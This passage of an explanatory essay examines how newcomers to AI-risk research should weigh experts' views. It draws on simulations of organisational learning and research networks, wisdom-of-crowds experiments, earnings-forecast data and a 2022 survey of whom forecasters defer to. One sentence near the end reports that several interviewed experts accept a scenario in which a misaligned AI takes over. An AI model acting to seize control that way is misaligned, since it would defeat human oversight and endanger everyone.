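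Replacing people can also keep an organisation from becoming too uniform. In March's simulation, each member had a fixed chance of leaving in each round and being replaced by a recruit with random beliefs. The recruits knew less, on average, than the people they replaced, but when members learned quickly from the code, moderate turnover still improved the code. It already contained most of what the old members knew, whereas a recruit occasionally disagreed with it and was right. When members learned slowly, turnover did harm, because people left before they had learned much. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which extends March's simulation, also found that a low level of turnover helps and makes up for fast learning by members. It found that experimentation helps greatly too, but only up to a point.

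Turnover mattered most when reality changed. March gave each fact a 2% chance of reversing each round. Without turnover, the code became moderately accurate and then fell to the level of chance, because members who all agreed had no way to notice changes in reality. With 10% of members leaving each round, the code stayed moderately accurate.

This part of the simulation fits AI risk well, because AI changes quickly and new people often join the field. But March's recruits arrived with beliefs that had nothing to do with the code. March warns that turnover is much less useful if an organisation hires people who already agree with it. A training programme that chooses applicants for how well they have absorbed the standard arguments could bring in many newcomers but little disagreement.

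The rule by which the code learns is harder to apply. Nobody in the simulation can check a fact directly, much like people studying a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Yet the code somehow learns only from members who know more than it does. A company might identify such people by their sales, but people in AI risk often can't tell who is right. If the field copied its most prominent members instead, its slow learners would preserve disagreement without correcting anything. Forecasts that people can check within a year or two, like those Todd compared with events, are one way to find out who knows more.

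In a separate model, March considers competitions in which only the best result counts. Ten independent projects may be worse on average than one coordinated project, but the best of the ten may still be better. If project quality has a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 above their mean, so a coordinated project would have to beat that mean by about 1.5 to match it. A field that needs one excellent idea can therefore succeed even if most of its projects fail. But March points out that more variation also makes very bad results more likely. A failed theory of how AI models work wastes a few years, while a project that helps somebody build a more dangerous AI system can harm everyone, so explorers have much less reason to take chances with projects of that kind.

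### Whether researchers should hear less from one another

Researchers can abandon a good idea even if nobody defers to anyone. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives an example in which four medical researchers are unsure whether a new treatment is better than the old one. They put the probability at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, and each works on the treatment she thinks is better. The new treatment is in fact better, but the two researchers who test it both get misleading results. All four agree that each such result has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

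After they share both results, their probabilities are 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody tests the new treatment again. Work on the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one, so they never find their mistake. The chance of this happening is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have been about 56% and she would have run another experiment.

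Each researcher responded correctly to the evidence, but they all received the same evidence at once and changed direction together. Asking newcomers to form independent impressions wouldn't prevent this, because these researchers had already formed their own.

Zollman then simulated groups of different sizes. When the new option was better, groups in which everyone saw everyone's results learned fastest but were also most likely to abandon it. Groups arranged in a ring, in which each person saw only two neighbours' results, were slower but more reliable, because a run of bad luck affected only a few people at a time and the others kept testing. When the old option was better, every kind of group eventually learned this, and having fewer connections only delayed it.

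*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) showed that the ring's advantage appears only when the problem is hard. In Zollman's simulations, the old option succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With six researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, raising the new option's success rate to 51% cut the ring's advantage to about two percentage points, and raising it to 53% effectively eliminated the advantage. The ring also helped less when there were more researchers or when each ran more trials.

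With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected groups found the better option 99.12% of the time, after an average of 20 rounds. Groups in a ring found it every time but took 1,977 rounds. If a round lasted a month, the connected group would finish in under two years and the ring in about 165 years, which is far too late for anyone who expects AGI in the 2030s.

Research on loss of control has some features of a hard problem, since researchers have little direct evidence and the differences between rival approaches may be small. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that hiding data from members does the most harm in a community in this position. They recommend recruiting more people, collecting more data, or having people test options they don't currently favour. They also argue that researchers usually can't tell in advance how hard their problem is, and that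 the models are too simplified to justify recommending a particular network for real communities. In related models where some members only want to sway the others, well-connected groups do better. That may apply to AI, where some of the people producing research have money at stake.

Their criticism does not undermine the more general finding that a community benefits from disagreeing for a while before it settles on an answer. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many of the methods that help teams solve complex problems work by prolonging this disagreement. Zollman (2025) reviews the subject in *Beliefs and Social Networks* and finds that, in models and experiments, diversity consistently helps with hard problems but helps little with easy ones. Communities can preserve diversity by limiting communication, or by having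 members who hold strong initial opinions or look mainly for evidence that they are right. These methods slow agreement, and some can split a community into hostile camps.

People can also preserve some diversity by being less strict about whom they copy. In simulations from *Better than Best*, groups whose members adopted a randomly chosen solution better than their own sometimes outperformed groups whose members always adopted the best one they knew of. A newcomer could learn from any researcher who clearly knows more than she does, instead of the one with the highest reputation. She would lose some accuracy, but it would be less likely that everyone copies the same person.

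### Groups that succeed where their members would fail

If stubborn people can help a group find the truth, then a way of thinking that is bad for one person may be good for a group. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks prove in *The Independence Thesis* that this can happen. Their thesis is that rational people can form an irrational group and that irrational people can form a rational one.

In the model, researchers repeatedly choose between several options, such as rival theories to test, and see the results. A method is successful if the probability of choosing a best option approaches 100% over time. Suppose a psychologist has a favourite theory. In round n, she tests it with probability 1/n, and otherwise she tests whichever theory has done best so far. Alone, she can fail, because she may never try a theory that is neither her favourite nor an early success. But if every theory is some researcher's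 favourite and the researchers are all connected, directly or through others, the whole group succeeds, because somebody gives the best theory a fair test, her neighbours see the results, and the news spreads to the rest of the group.

Conversely, researchers who would each succeed alone can fail as a group. Suppose a researcher tries a theory at random with probability 1/n in round n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so she never stops exploring, and alone she eventually finds the best theory. Suppose she then joins a group and sees three times as many experiments as she performs. Since she has more evidence, she lowers the probability of a random choice to 1/n³. The sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … is only about 1.2, so she can expect to make about one random choice in her whole career. If everyone in the group does the same, they may all settle on a worse theory and never find the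 best one.

A person can reasonably explore less when she has seen more evidence, but the group fails because each member relies on evidence from colleagues who are also exploring less. Newcomers could make a similar mistake about checking arguments. There might be nobody looking for errors if each newcomer assumes that many clever people already have.

What is good for a person can still predict what is good for a group. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also prove that if each member's method would succeed in any group, a group of such people will succeed too. Only methods that depend on what other people do can work well for a person alone but badly in a group.

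Their definition of success has no deadline, so it fits AI risk poorly. A researcher who returns to her favourite theory with probability 1/n in round n does so only about five times in the first hundred rounds, unless that theory is also doing best. If AGI arrives in 2033, a method that guarantees only eventual success may be useless. The proofs also assume that researchers can see how well each choice turned out. The importance of coverage does carry over to AI risk, because the group of enthusiasts succeeded only if every option had at least one enthusiast.

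### Why people left alone explore too little

In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (2016), Kummerfeld and Zollman used simulations to challenge the idea that scientists do best when institutions leave them alone. In the model, as Rosenstock and colleagues describe it, eight researchers choose between an option that always yields zero and one that yields more on average but varies a great deal. They usually choose the option with the better average so far, but with a fixed probability they explore by choosing the other. When they rarely explored, the group did better connected in a ring, as in Zollman's earlier work, but when they explored often, it did better if everyone saw everyone's results.

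This suggests a way around the dispute over communication. A field with enough explorers can share all its results, because somebody will keep testing an option after a run of bad luck. The network effects in this model also shrank when Rosenstock and colleagues made the better option easier to recognise. But it is easier for a field to explore more and share everything than to keep researchers ignorant of one another's work.

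However, exploration is a *public good*, which means that one person makes the sacrifice and everyone benefits. Suppose a researcher must give up 1 unit of progress on her own career to test an unpopular idea, and the result is worth 0.3 units to each of eight researchers, including her. The group gains 2.4 units, but she gains only 0.3, so she doesn't run the test unless she is generous or somebody pays her. Zollman concludes in a review that individuals may therefore explore less than would be best for the group.

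Newcomers to AI risk may have the freshest ideas in the field but the least freedom to pursue them, because a failed project may hurt their careers more than it would hurt an established researcher's. Someone with a permanent job can survive three years of failed experiments. A newcomer who spends her first three years on an idea that nobody else understands may have no mentor and nothing to show an employer.

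*Science Utopia?* (2026) suggests that merely encouraging people to explore can backfire. In its simulation, AI language models played researchers over ten years. Some moved far from their earlier work, some stayed close to it, and "cautious explorers" looked for new subjects that built on what they already knew. Worlds with many explorers covered a wider range of topics at first, but more of their researchers dropped out, and research ended up less diverse. Cautious exploration kept it diverse for longer. Language models playing scientists are weak evidence about how people behave, but the result makes sense if unusual work makes it harder to keep a job. A newcomer might reduce the risk by applying a skill she already has to a neglected question, as Leila could if she used to design computer chips.

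Not everyone in a field has to explore. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists searching among research approaches of different quality. They found that explorers, whom they called "mavericks", made followers more productive, and concluded that a mixture of the two is ideal in many areas of research. The best proportion depends on the problem, but a mixture means most newcomers could follow the experts without doing harm, as long as some don't.

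### Three roles

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum has proposed that people decide how much to defer by asking what job they are doing for the community. Someone who thinks of good reasoning as a personal project will probably look for a balance between exploration and exploitation. If she thinks about what the community can achieve together, it may be better for her to specialise. The commenter describes three roles:

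- *Decision-makers* allocate money, work or power. Their choices are only as good as their beliefs, so they should defer whenever somebody probably has better information. Other people should be careful about deferring to them in turn, because their opinions may already be copies.
- *Explorers* look for ideas that could solve open problems. They should avoid thinking like everyone else, favour neglected approaches, and arrange with other explorers to search in different places. They can be wrong about many things that others have right if they are right about something important that others have wrong.
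- *Forecasters* try to hold accurate beliefs that other people can safely adopt. They have no reason to be unusual for its own sake, but they have to avoid starting information cascades.

Forecasters sometimes do this by reporting their independent impressions. At other times they should say how strongly their evidence supports a claim. For example, Adam could tell Beatrice that his evidence multiplied the odds by 12. The commenter also warns forecasters against ignoring good evidence just because it is hard to explain.

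Everyone has more than one role, and people can change roles. A researcher may be an explorer when she chooses an experiment and a decision-maker when she chooses where to donate. This answers the objection that few people would want to be an explorer or a follower all the time. But keeping two views separate is already difficult, and it may be especially hard for an explorer who spends half her week deferring as a decision-maker.

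The advice to decision-makers needs two qualifications, which came up in a forum discussion of a hypothetical $5 million grant. One participant thought that a funder who ignored other people's views would usually make a worse decision, but that funders, like venture capitalists, should not all rely on the same average opinion. Funders who use somewhat different judgments will support a wider range of projects, and without them nobody would pay the explorers.

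Another participant objected to counting people's overall opinions of an organisation without knowing their reasons. Suppose a grant is worthwhile only if AI risk is high *and* the organisation is the best one working on it. Each claim starts with a 50% probability, and the two are independent. Alice and Bob have both seen evidence that raises the first claim to 90%, and Carol has seen evidence that raises the second to 90%. All three put the probability that the grant is worthwhile at 45%. Combining what Bob and Carol know gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Combining what Alice and Bob know can't raise it above 50%, because neither knows anything about the organisation. A funder who averaged any of these opinions would get 45%. The first participant replied that nobody has time to find out everyone's reasons, and that an opinion without reasons is still better than nothing. Both points can hold if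 the funder asks about the separate claims first and uses overall opinions only when those answers aren't available.

Leila has no money to give away, and after six months nobody should treat her as a forecaster. But she has time, and she has spent fewer years on any one approach than an established researcher. That makes exploring attractive, though she may not know enough to tell a neglected idea from one that people tried and dropped for good reasons. She can ask experts what they have tried, which lets her use their knowledge without adopting their ranking of what to do next. She is also making a decision about her own life, and for that she should use the most accurate beliefs she can get, including other people's. She might accept the forecasters' dates, use them to work out how many years a project can take, and choose a project that few people are working on.

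An explorer's findings will help the field only if somebody with influence notices them. If decision-makers defer to forecasters, and forecasters read only well-known researchers, an explorer could be right for years without affecting where any money goes. In March's simulation, slow learners helped most when the organization's code changed quickly to match the members who knew more. A field that already has people working on unpopular ideas may therefore gain more from a forecaster who reads their work carefully than from another explorer.

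## Whether seeing other people's answers makes a crowd less accurate

People who want newcomers to judge for themselves expect a group to become less accurate when its members see one another's answers, while people who favour deference expect the loss to be small or avoidable. Researchers have tested this by asking groups for facts or predictions, letting some people see others' answers, and checking the answers' accuracy. Seeing other answers usually makes each person more accurate. The effect on the accuracy of the group's average or majority answer varies widely, depending mainly on who sees whose answers and when.

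### Guessing Swiss crime figures

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and answered six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006 and how long its border with Italy is. They answered each question five times and earned money for every answer within 40% of the truth, and more for closer ones. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's answers on another two, and nothing on the remaining two.

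When students saw other people's answers, their own moved closer together, but the error of the group's combined estimate hardly changed and, if anything, fell slightly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. To measure this, the researchers counted the answers on each side of the truth and used the smaller number as the group's score. A group of 12 could score at most six, and a score of zero meant that everyone had guessed too high or everyone too low. Seeing other answers lowered the score by about one and made the students more confident. An official who consulted such a group would find close agreement and high confidence, and might not suspect that the right answer lay near the edge of the range or outside it.

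*Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* (Farrell, 2011) reanalyzed the same data and found that the individual students had become more accurate. In *Reply to Farrell* (2011), Rauhut and the other original researchers agreed and said that this was to be expected. By the identity that links a crowd's error to its diversity, if the crowd's error stays the same and diversity falls, the average individual error must fall too.

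Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, apply the same identity to changes over time. The average individual squared error can fall while the group's squared error rises, and this happens whenever diversity falls by more than the group's squared error rises.

If the two forecasters who said 2030 and 2050 talked and both settled on 2048, and AGI then arrived in 2040, each would be off by 8 years instead of 10. But their average, which was exactly right before they talked, would now be off by 8 years too. Anyone who wanted the pair's combined estimate would have done better to ask before the conversation.

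Pilgrim and Becker checked this pattern in data from six earlier papers, covering 2,236 cases of a group answering a question. Diversity fell in 90% of them. Under most conditions, people who changed their answers were more likely to improve than to get worse, often even when their group got worse. In the least favourable condition, in which the group got worse and one person had much more influence than the rest, they did no better or worse than chance. People who had been the most accurate on other questions benefited about as often as everyone else.

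These results support the claim that a newcomer who wants accurate beliefs should listen to other people. They also suggest that experts should listen, as long as they don't give the group too much weight. But such results don't by themselves show whether the group becomes more accurate.

The group's answer also depends on how the estimates are combined. Switzerland registered 9,272 assaults in 2006, but the ordinary average of the students' first guesses was 135,051 because a few guesses were enormous. Their geometric mean, which reduces the effect of very large guesses, was 6,039. Across all six questions, the ordinary average was closer to the truth than an individual's guess only 21% of the time, compared with 77% for the geometric mean. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by their geometric means, but they showed the students the ordinary average. They suspect that this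 inflated number pulled low guesses up towards the truth, which would explain the slight improvement.

AI timelines can be lopsided in the same way. If nine people expect AGI in 2035 and one expects it in 2200, the average is about 2051, roughly 16 years later than nine of the ten forecasts. Readers of a workshop report that gave this average would learn little about what the participants think.

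### Who gets heard

The students in Zurich all saw the same information about the group, so nobody was in a special position. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) compared groups like this with groups that had a dominant member. They asked 1,360 people recruited online to estimate things from pictures, such as the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Participants had a minute for each answer and could revise it twice.

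Some participants joined networks of 40 in which each person saw the average answer of four others. Others joined star-shaped networks of 40, in which one randomly chosen person saw the average answer of the other 39, and those 39 saw only that person's answer. The researchers ran 13 networks of each kind. A third set of participants revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

In the equal networks, the groups became more accurate even though their answers became less diverse. The average distance between the group's mean and the truth fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of people's first answers, and it fell in 12 of the 13 networks. Individual error fell by 23%, compared with 3% among people who revised alone.

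The groups improved because people with better first answers tended to change them less, which gave those answers more weight in the final average. This pattern remained, though weaker, when the researchers compared people who were equally far from their neighbours' average, so it wasn't only because accurate people often start close to that average and have less reason to move. The pattern was also strongest in the groups that improved most.

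The star networks did not become reliably more or less accurate overall, because the effect depended on the first answer of the person in the middle. The error of the group's mean fell by 43% when that answer pulled the group towards the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. This matches Golub and Jackson's model of a group with a leader.

People presumably chose a leader in AI risk for knowing something, which isn't how the experiment chose the person in the middle of the star. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a well-chosen leader would help. It does show that having 39 other people in the group gives little protection against one person's errors if they can see only that person's answers.

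Becker and colleagues think the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement like theirs. But the improvement may not be reliable. In a later experiment with financial forecasts, Becker found that individuals again became more accurate, while the accuracy of the group's average barely changed. The safest conclusion is that in equal networks, seeing other people's answers does little harm to the group's average and sometimes improves it.

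A group can also become centralised without anyone planning it. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvat, 2020), informal discussion behaved much like a centralised network, because talkative or persuasive people gained influence. Influence in a workshop may therefore be unequal even if everyone is allowed to speak. If one person at Leila's table is confident and has met several famous researchers, that person may have much more influence than the others.

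According to the mathematics in Pilgrim and Becker, unequal influence moves a group towards the truth when influence follows accuracy more closely than it follows closeness to the group's average. Accurate people are often close to the average too, but only influence that follows accuracy helps the group to move. If the average estimate is ten years too late and the most respected people give answers near it, their influence keeps the group's estimate where it is or makes it worse.

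Even then, a group can give its best member too much influence. Suppose the truth is 100 and four people guess 70, 76, 124 and 130. Their average is exactly right, but if they all copied one of the two closest guessers, the group's estimate would be off by 24. Pilgrim and Becker couldn't test this part of their theory, because the earlier experiments hadn't measured how much influence each person had.

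How much a group loses by following one central person also depends on how its first guesses are spread. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) found this in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, which reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people. Following a central person is most harmful when the crowd's average is good to begin with. In the Zurich data, a student picked at random was closer to the truth than the ordinary average almost four times out of five, so a group using that average would usually have done better by copying one student.

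### Forecasts of company earnings

Estimize is a website where professional analysts, students and others predict companies' earnings per share for the next quarter. Its users had money or reputation at stake and could do their own research, so their task resembles AI forecasting more than guessing the number of candies in a jar does. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied 38,115 forecasts that 2,516 users made between 2012 and 2015. The site's records showed whether each user had looked at a page with the current consensus and other people's forecasts before making a prediction.

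Users who looked at the page made slightly more accurate forecasts. But for 59% of earnings announcements, Da and Huang found that the average of the forecasts made without looking was closer to the truth than the average of those made after looking. The forecasts made after looking were individually more accurate in 54% of cases but more diverse in only 41%, and the loss of diversity outweighed the gain in accuracy.

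The researchers also estimated how much weight users gave to their own information. They compared users' errors with their forecasts' distances from the consensus to estimate 1 − h/k, where h is the weight that would make a user's own forecast most accurate and k is the weight the user actually gives. The estimate was 0.424 for users who hadn't looked at the page and 0.150 for those who had. This means that users who hadn't looked gave their own information about 1.7 times the weight that was best for their own accuracy, while those who had looked gave it about 1.2 times that weight. Looking at the page therefore brought users closer to their best individual weight, but it made their combined forecast worse. The study measured this conflict between individual and collective accuracy outside a laboratory.

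In those comparisons, users chose whether to look at other people's forecasts. Perhaps they looked when they knew little, and their ignorance explains the poorer consensus. Da and Huang therefore ran experiments with Estimize in 2015, in which the site hid other people's forecasts from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen companies. As before, individual forecasts were more accurate on average when users could see other people's, but the consensus was more accurate when they couldn't.

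After making a blind forecast, users could see the page and revise. In a pilot with 13 companies, the average of the blind forecasts beat the average of the revised ones ten times, lost twice and tied once. The sample is small, but the comparison is useful because the same people made both sets of forecasts. According to the Mendoza School of Business, where Da works, the blind consensus beat Wall Street's 64% of the time, compared with 57% when users could see other estimates. In November 2015, Estimize began hiding the consensus from everyone, and its forecasts became more accurate over the following year.

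Sharing hurt accuracy on Estimize but not in the equal networks because the timing was different. Becker and colleagues' participants all recorded a first answer before seeing anyone else's, whereas Estimize users arrived one after another, and many saw the consensus before forming a view. A late user's private knowledge might therefore never reach the site. Early errors were also more likely to survive into the final consensus when more of the later users had looked at the Estimize page.

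Timing can't be the whole explanation, because the pilot's users made blind forecasts first, and their average still usually got worse after they revised them. Unequal influence may have contributed. Da and Huang ranked users by how often others viewed their forecasts, giving more weight to views from people who were themselves widely viewed. The most influential users were no more accurate than the rest, but the final consensus tended to follow them. When they were optimistic about a company whose share price was falling, the consensus became less accurate.

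On Estimize, which kept public records of accuracy, forecasters did not become widely read by being right. Newcomers have even less reason to assume that widely read forecasters are right about events decades away, because nobody has a track record of predicting them.

### Answering one after another

Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out when people estimate numbers, but not when they choose between two options, which is closer to the cascade model. Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, asked people questions with two possible answers, such as which of two shapes is larger or whether Picasso or Dalí painted a certain picture. In one condition people answered in turn after seeing earlier choices, and in the other they answered independently.

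In eight laboratory sessions with 25 questions that most people could answer, the majority was right in 160 of 200 cases when people answered in turn and in 179 of 200 when they answered independently. Independent answers did better in seven sessions and tied in the other. *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, from the EUI, where the researchers worked, reports that seeing earlier answers still made the average participant more accurate.

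The researchers then ran the experiment online with groups of up to 100. On easy questions, later participants eventually corrected early mistakes. On difficult ones, if the first few people were wrong, the majority was still wrong after 100 answers. Their mathematical model shows how both can happen. Suppose people copy fairly strongly. If 70% of them would be right answering alone, a large enough group settles on the correct answer. If only 60% would be, the group can settle with either nearly everyone right or only 19% right, and the first few answers can determine which.

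This makes the order of speakers at a workshop more important than it seems. If the organiser asks whether a research programme is promising and starts with the most senior person, the show of hands may reveal little about anyone else's judgment. Asking everyone to write down an answer first would avoid this. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* notes in its abstract that earlier experiments had found that groups improve when people vote independently and then revise after seeing the votes. It reports that seeing other people's votes instead makes groups less accurate when nobody votes independently first.

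Independence doesn't make a group accurate, however, if its members tend to be wrong. On questions that most people got wrong alone, independent groups of 100 had a correct majority only 9% of the time, compared with 30% for groups that answered in turn. When a misconception is common, a large independent vote will almost certainly be wrong, but when people answer in turn, a few early correct answers can occasionally lead others to the right one. Frey and van de Rijt saw no such gain in online groups of 15, and they had designed the experiments for easier questions, so this result is less secure than the main one.

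*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* tested a version of the Delphi method, in which people answer privately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The group's final accuracy depended strongly on how "tricky" the question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly. Most of the learning came from people who had been willing to say they were undecided.

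Accurate people in the equal networks helped the crowd by holding to their answers, but this pattern is also less helpful when a question is tricky. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015) addresses the problem that talking draws a crowd with a shared bias closer together around its wrong answer, and proposes using differences in how much individuals yield to others. That could work where the stubborn people know more, but on a tricky question they may be the ones who hold the misconception most firmly.

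Despite these dangers, people copy others too little for their own good. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 experiments based on the cascade model. When people would have done best to follow others against their own private evidence, they earned only 53% of the possible reward, slightly more than they would have earned at random. The finding fits the behavior of the Estimize users who gave their own information too much weight and of the stubborn participants whom Rich and Liu described as possible cooperators.

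Advice to defer more would therefore help many individuals, but if they all took it, cascades would probably become more common. Newcomers to AI risk may also be less stubborn than these participants, who were looking at the anonymous choices of strangers no better informed than themselves. Leila is listening to people who have studied the subject for years, some of whom may later decide whether to hire her.

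### Sharing reasons and working apart

In most of these experiments, people saw answers without reasons. Showing more answers doesn't seem to be much of a substitute for reasons. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021, *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*) found that people's accuracy improved about as much when they saw only an average as when they saw all the individual estimates. A person who sees that somebody disagrees still doesn't know whether the other person has better evidence.

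Discussion can give people information that they wouldn't get from seeing only each other's numerical answers. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas et al., 2018) reports an experiment in which 5,180 people at a live event answered questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of initial individual answers.

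Because the groups were separate, a persuasive person could mislead only four companions, rather than everyone as in one large discussion, so averaging the groups' answers could still cancel out their errors. People also had their own answers before the discussion began. A large reading course on AI risk could copy this design by having small groups discuss a forecast separately before anyone compares the results.

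The Good Judgment Project tested teamwork on harder questions over a longer period. It recruited thousands of volunteers to predict political and economic events in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. It randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to work in teams, where they could share information and discuss their reasons. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that team members forecast more accurately than those who worked alone.

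That result concerns the accuracy of individual forecasters, and the Estimize study shows why it doesn't settle what happens to a combined forecast. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) offers some evidence about combined forecasts from the same tournament. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 events, either by stating probabilities or by trading in a prediction market, where prices reflect what traders think will happen. The market beat a simple average of the stated probabilities. But the teams' forecasts beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted the result for excessive caution or confidence. Sharing within teams therefore didn't prevent the crowd from being very accurate.

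Sharing reasons may not fully explain the teams' accuracy. Team members could also divide up the reading and remind one another to update old forecasts, and some probably worked harder because colleagues were watching. They also got scores as events happened, so they could learn whose reasoning to trust. A reading group on AI risk can easily divide up the reading, but it can get scores only if it makes predictions that come due while the group still exists.

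The timing of seeing other people's answers also matters for problem-solving. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) gave groups of three people a map of cities and asked them to find the shortest route that visited every city. Some people saw their partners' routes in every round, some only in occasional rounds, and others never.

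People who never saw other routes often found the best one, but their average was poor. People in constant contact had a better average but found the best route less often, because they explored less. Those in occasional contact had a high average and found the best route about as often as those who worked separately. This resembles the result of Zollman's simulations, but here the participants were people who could see immediately how long a route was. Researchers with rival ideas about AI safety might likewise benefit from working apart for a few months between meetings, if they have some way to recognise progress.

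Newcomers may now get the same advice without meeting, because they ask the same AI model. The model is then like the centre of a star network, connected to perhaps millions of people. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, let 991 people consult an AI assistant while answering six forecasting questions. People given either of two more capable assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than those given a weaker one that made no numerical predictions. The data did not consistently support the concern that AI assistance would make the crowd less accurate by making its forecasts less diverse.

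One of the assistants that helped had been told to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events happen. This suggests that some of the benefit came from talking a question through. The experiment is reassuring about a few short-term forecasts, but it can't show what happens if a model has a mistaken view of AI risk and thousands of newcomers learn the subject from it.

### From candy jars to AI risk

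The laboratory tasks isolate the effect of hearing other people's answers, but this also makes them unlike most of a newcomer's life. Participants in the picture experiments had a minute to answer and couldn't look for new evidence. Someone learning about AI has months, so deference could also affect what evidence she finds. She might look for less, or she might use the experts' reasons to find better evidence than she would have found alone. An experiment that gives everyone a fixed picture can't detect either effect.

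Social pressure was also weak in most of the experiments. Lorenz and colleagues deliberately excluded leaders, persuasion and competition, and paid people only for being right. In a small field, disagreement can affect friendships and careers, so influence could do more harm than it did in their Zurich experiment, particularly if newcomers say things they don't believe.

The most important difference is that nobody knows whether AI risk is a tricky question, one on which most people share a misconception. Private answers are much less valuable if it is than if independent estimates of, say, an AGI date err in both directions. The forecasts that Todd compared with events were mostly wrong in the same direction, as we would expect of a tricky question, but we can't tell a tricky question from an easy one beforehand just because people agree on the answer.

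Earnings forecasts and the Good Judgment tournament are better guides than guesses about candy jars, because forecasters had to predict real events from incomplete evidence. But those events had deadlines and clear outcomes, so the results are most relevant to questions such as whether an AI system will pass a particular test within a year. They are much weaker evidence about how to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

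Whether people should see one another's forecasts also depends on who will use them. Seeing them consistently makes individuals more accurate, which is a good reason to share them if each newcomer will choose a career based on her own belief. If a funder or a government will combine the forecasts, the Estimize results are a good reason to collect them before people see the consensus. One group can serve both purposes by collecting forecasts once before people see the others' and again afterward.

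At Leila's workshop, the organiser could ask everyone to write down a date for AGI and a few predictions about the coming year, then collect the answers before anyone speaks. People could then discuss their reasons in separate small groups and write down revised answers. Discussion usually makes people's beliefs more accurate, so Leila could benefit from it, and the organiser would still have her original answer of 2045. A year later, the organiser could check which set of short-term predictions had the more accurate average, as Estimize did, and use answers from that round the next time.

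## How concentrated and how accurate the views newcomers borrow are

Dates that people write down before a discussion aren't independent if the writers all got them from the same place. If most of the people at Leila's workshop follow the same two or three forecasters, the organiser will collect those forecasters' opinions many times over. So it matters how many sources the field relies on and whether they tend to be wrong together.

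### Whom people said they followed in 2022

Clarke's survey about deference on AI timelines ran in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. Ninety-one users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site, named the three sources they deferred to most, in order. They could name themselves if they relied on their own independent impression.

Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Four people were in the middle of the list: Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy; Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher; Yudkowsky; and Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Everyone else was named much less often. The order changed only slightly when Clarke and a colleague gave three points for a first choice,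 two for a second and one for a third.

Counting names can make people's sources look more varied than they are. Clarke judged that Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so the analysis also counted them as one group. It grouped Yudkowsky with his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and put Kokotajlo in a group alone. Even this grouping may miss some overlap, as a commenter suspected that several of the less popular sources followed someone in the main groups. The survey recorded only whom people listened to directly, whereas influence in Golub and Jackson's sense also includes indirect influence through other people.

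The answers are weak evidence about the whole field. Anyone who saw the announcement could respond, and people with views of their own may have been keener to do so. The survey didn't measure how much weight respondents gave each source, so someone who put herself first and Cotra second might have relied on herself for 90% of her estimate or for 40%. It also didn't settle how much checking turns a borrowed view into one's own. Another commenter thought that people might deceive themselves about this, because it is uncomfortable to admit having no view, and suggested that the results answered the question "Who do people claim to defer to?" If that is right, people deferred more than they reported.

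Later evidence comes from interviews and is less direct. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked about the field's mistakes, four said people didn't think enough for themselves. Alex Turner complained of "hero worship" towards a few leaders, and Ole Jorgensen thought many people were deferring without realising it. Jamie Bernardi pointed out that the field had become a major voice in AI policy, so a mistake by a few leaders could now affect governments too.

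The same interviews showed more disagreement than the interviewer had expected. Seven experts thought the first human-level AI would resemble today's language models, and four thought it would be quite different. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. But the interviewer had chosen people partly because their opinions differed, asked them to set other people's views aside, and couldn't get anyone from MIRI to take part. The interviews therefore show that senior people have conflicting independent impressions, but they provide little evidence about how many newcomers have independent impressions at all.

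### A date that many people borrowed

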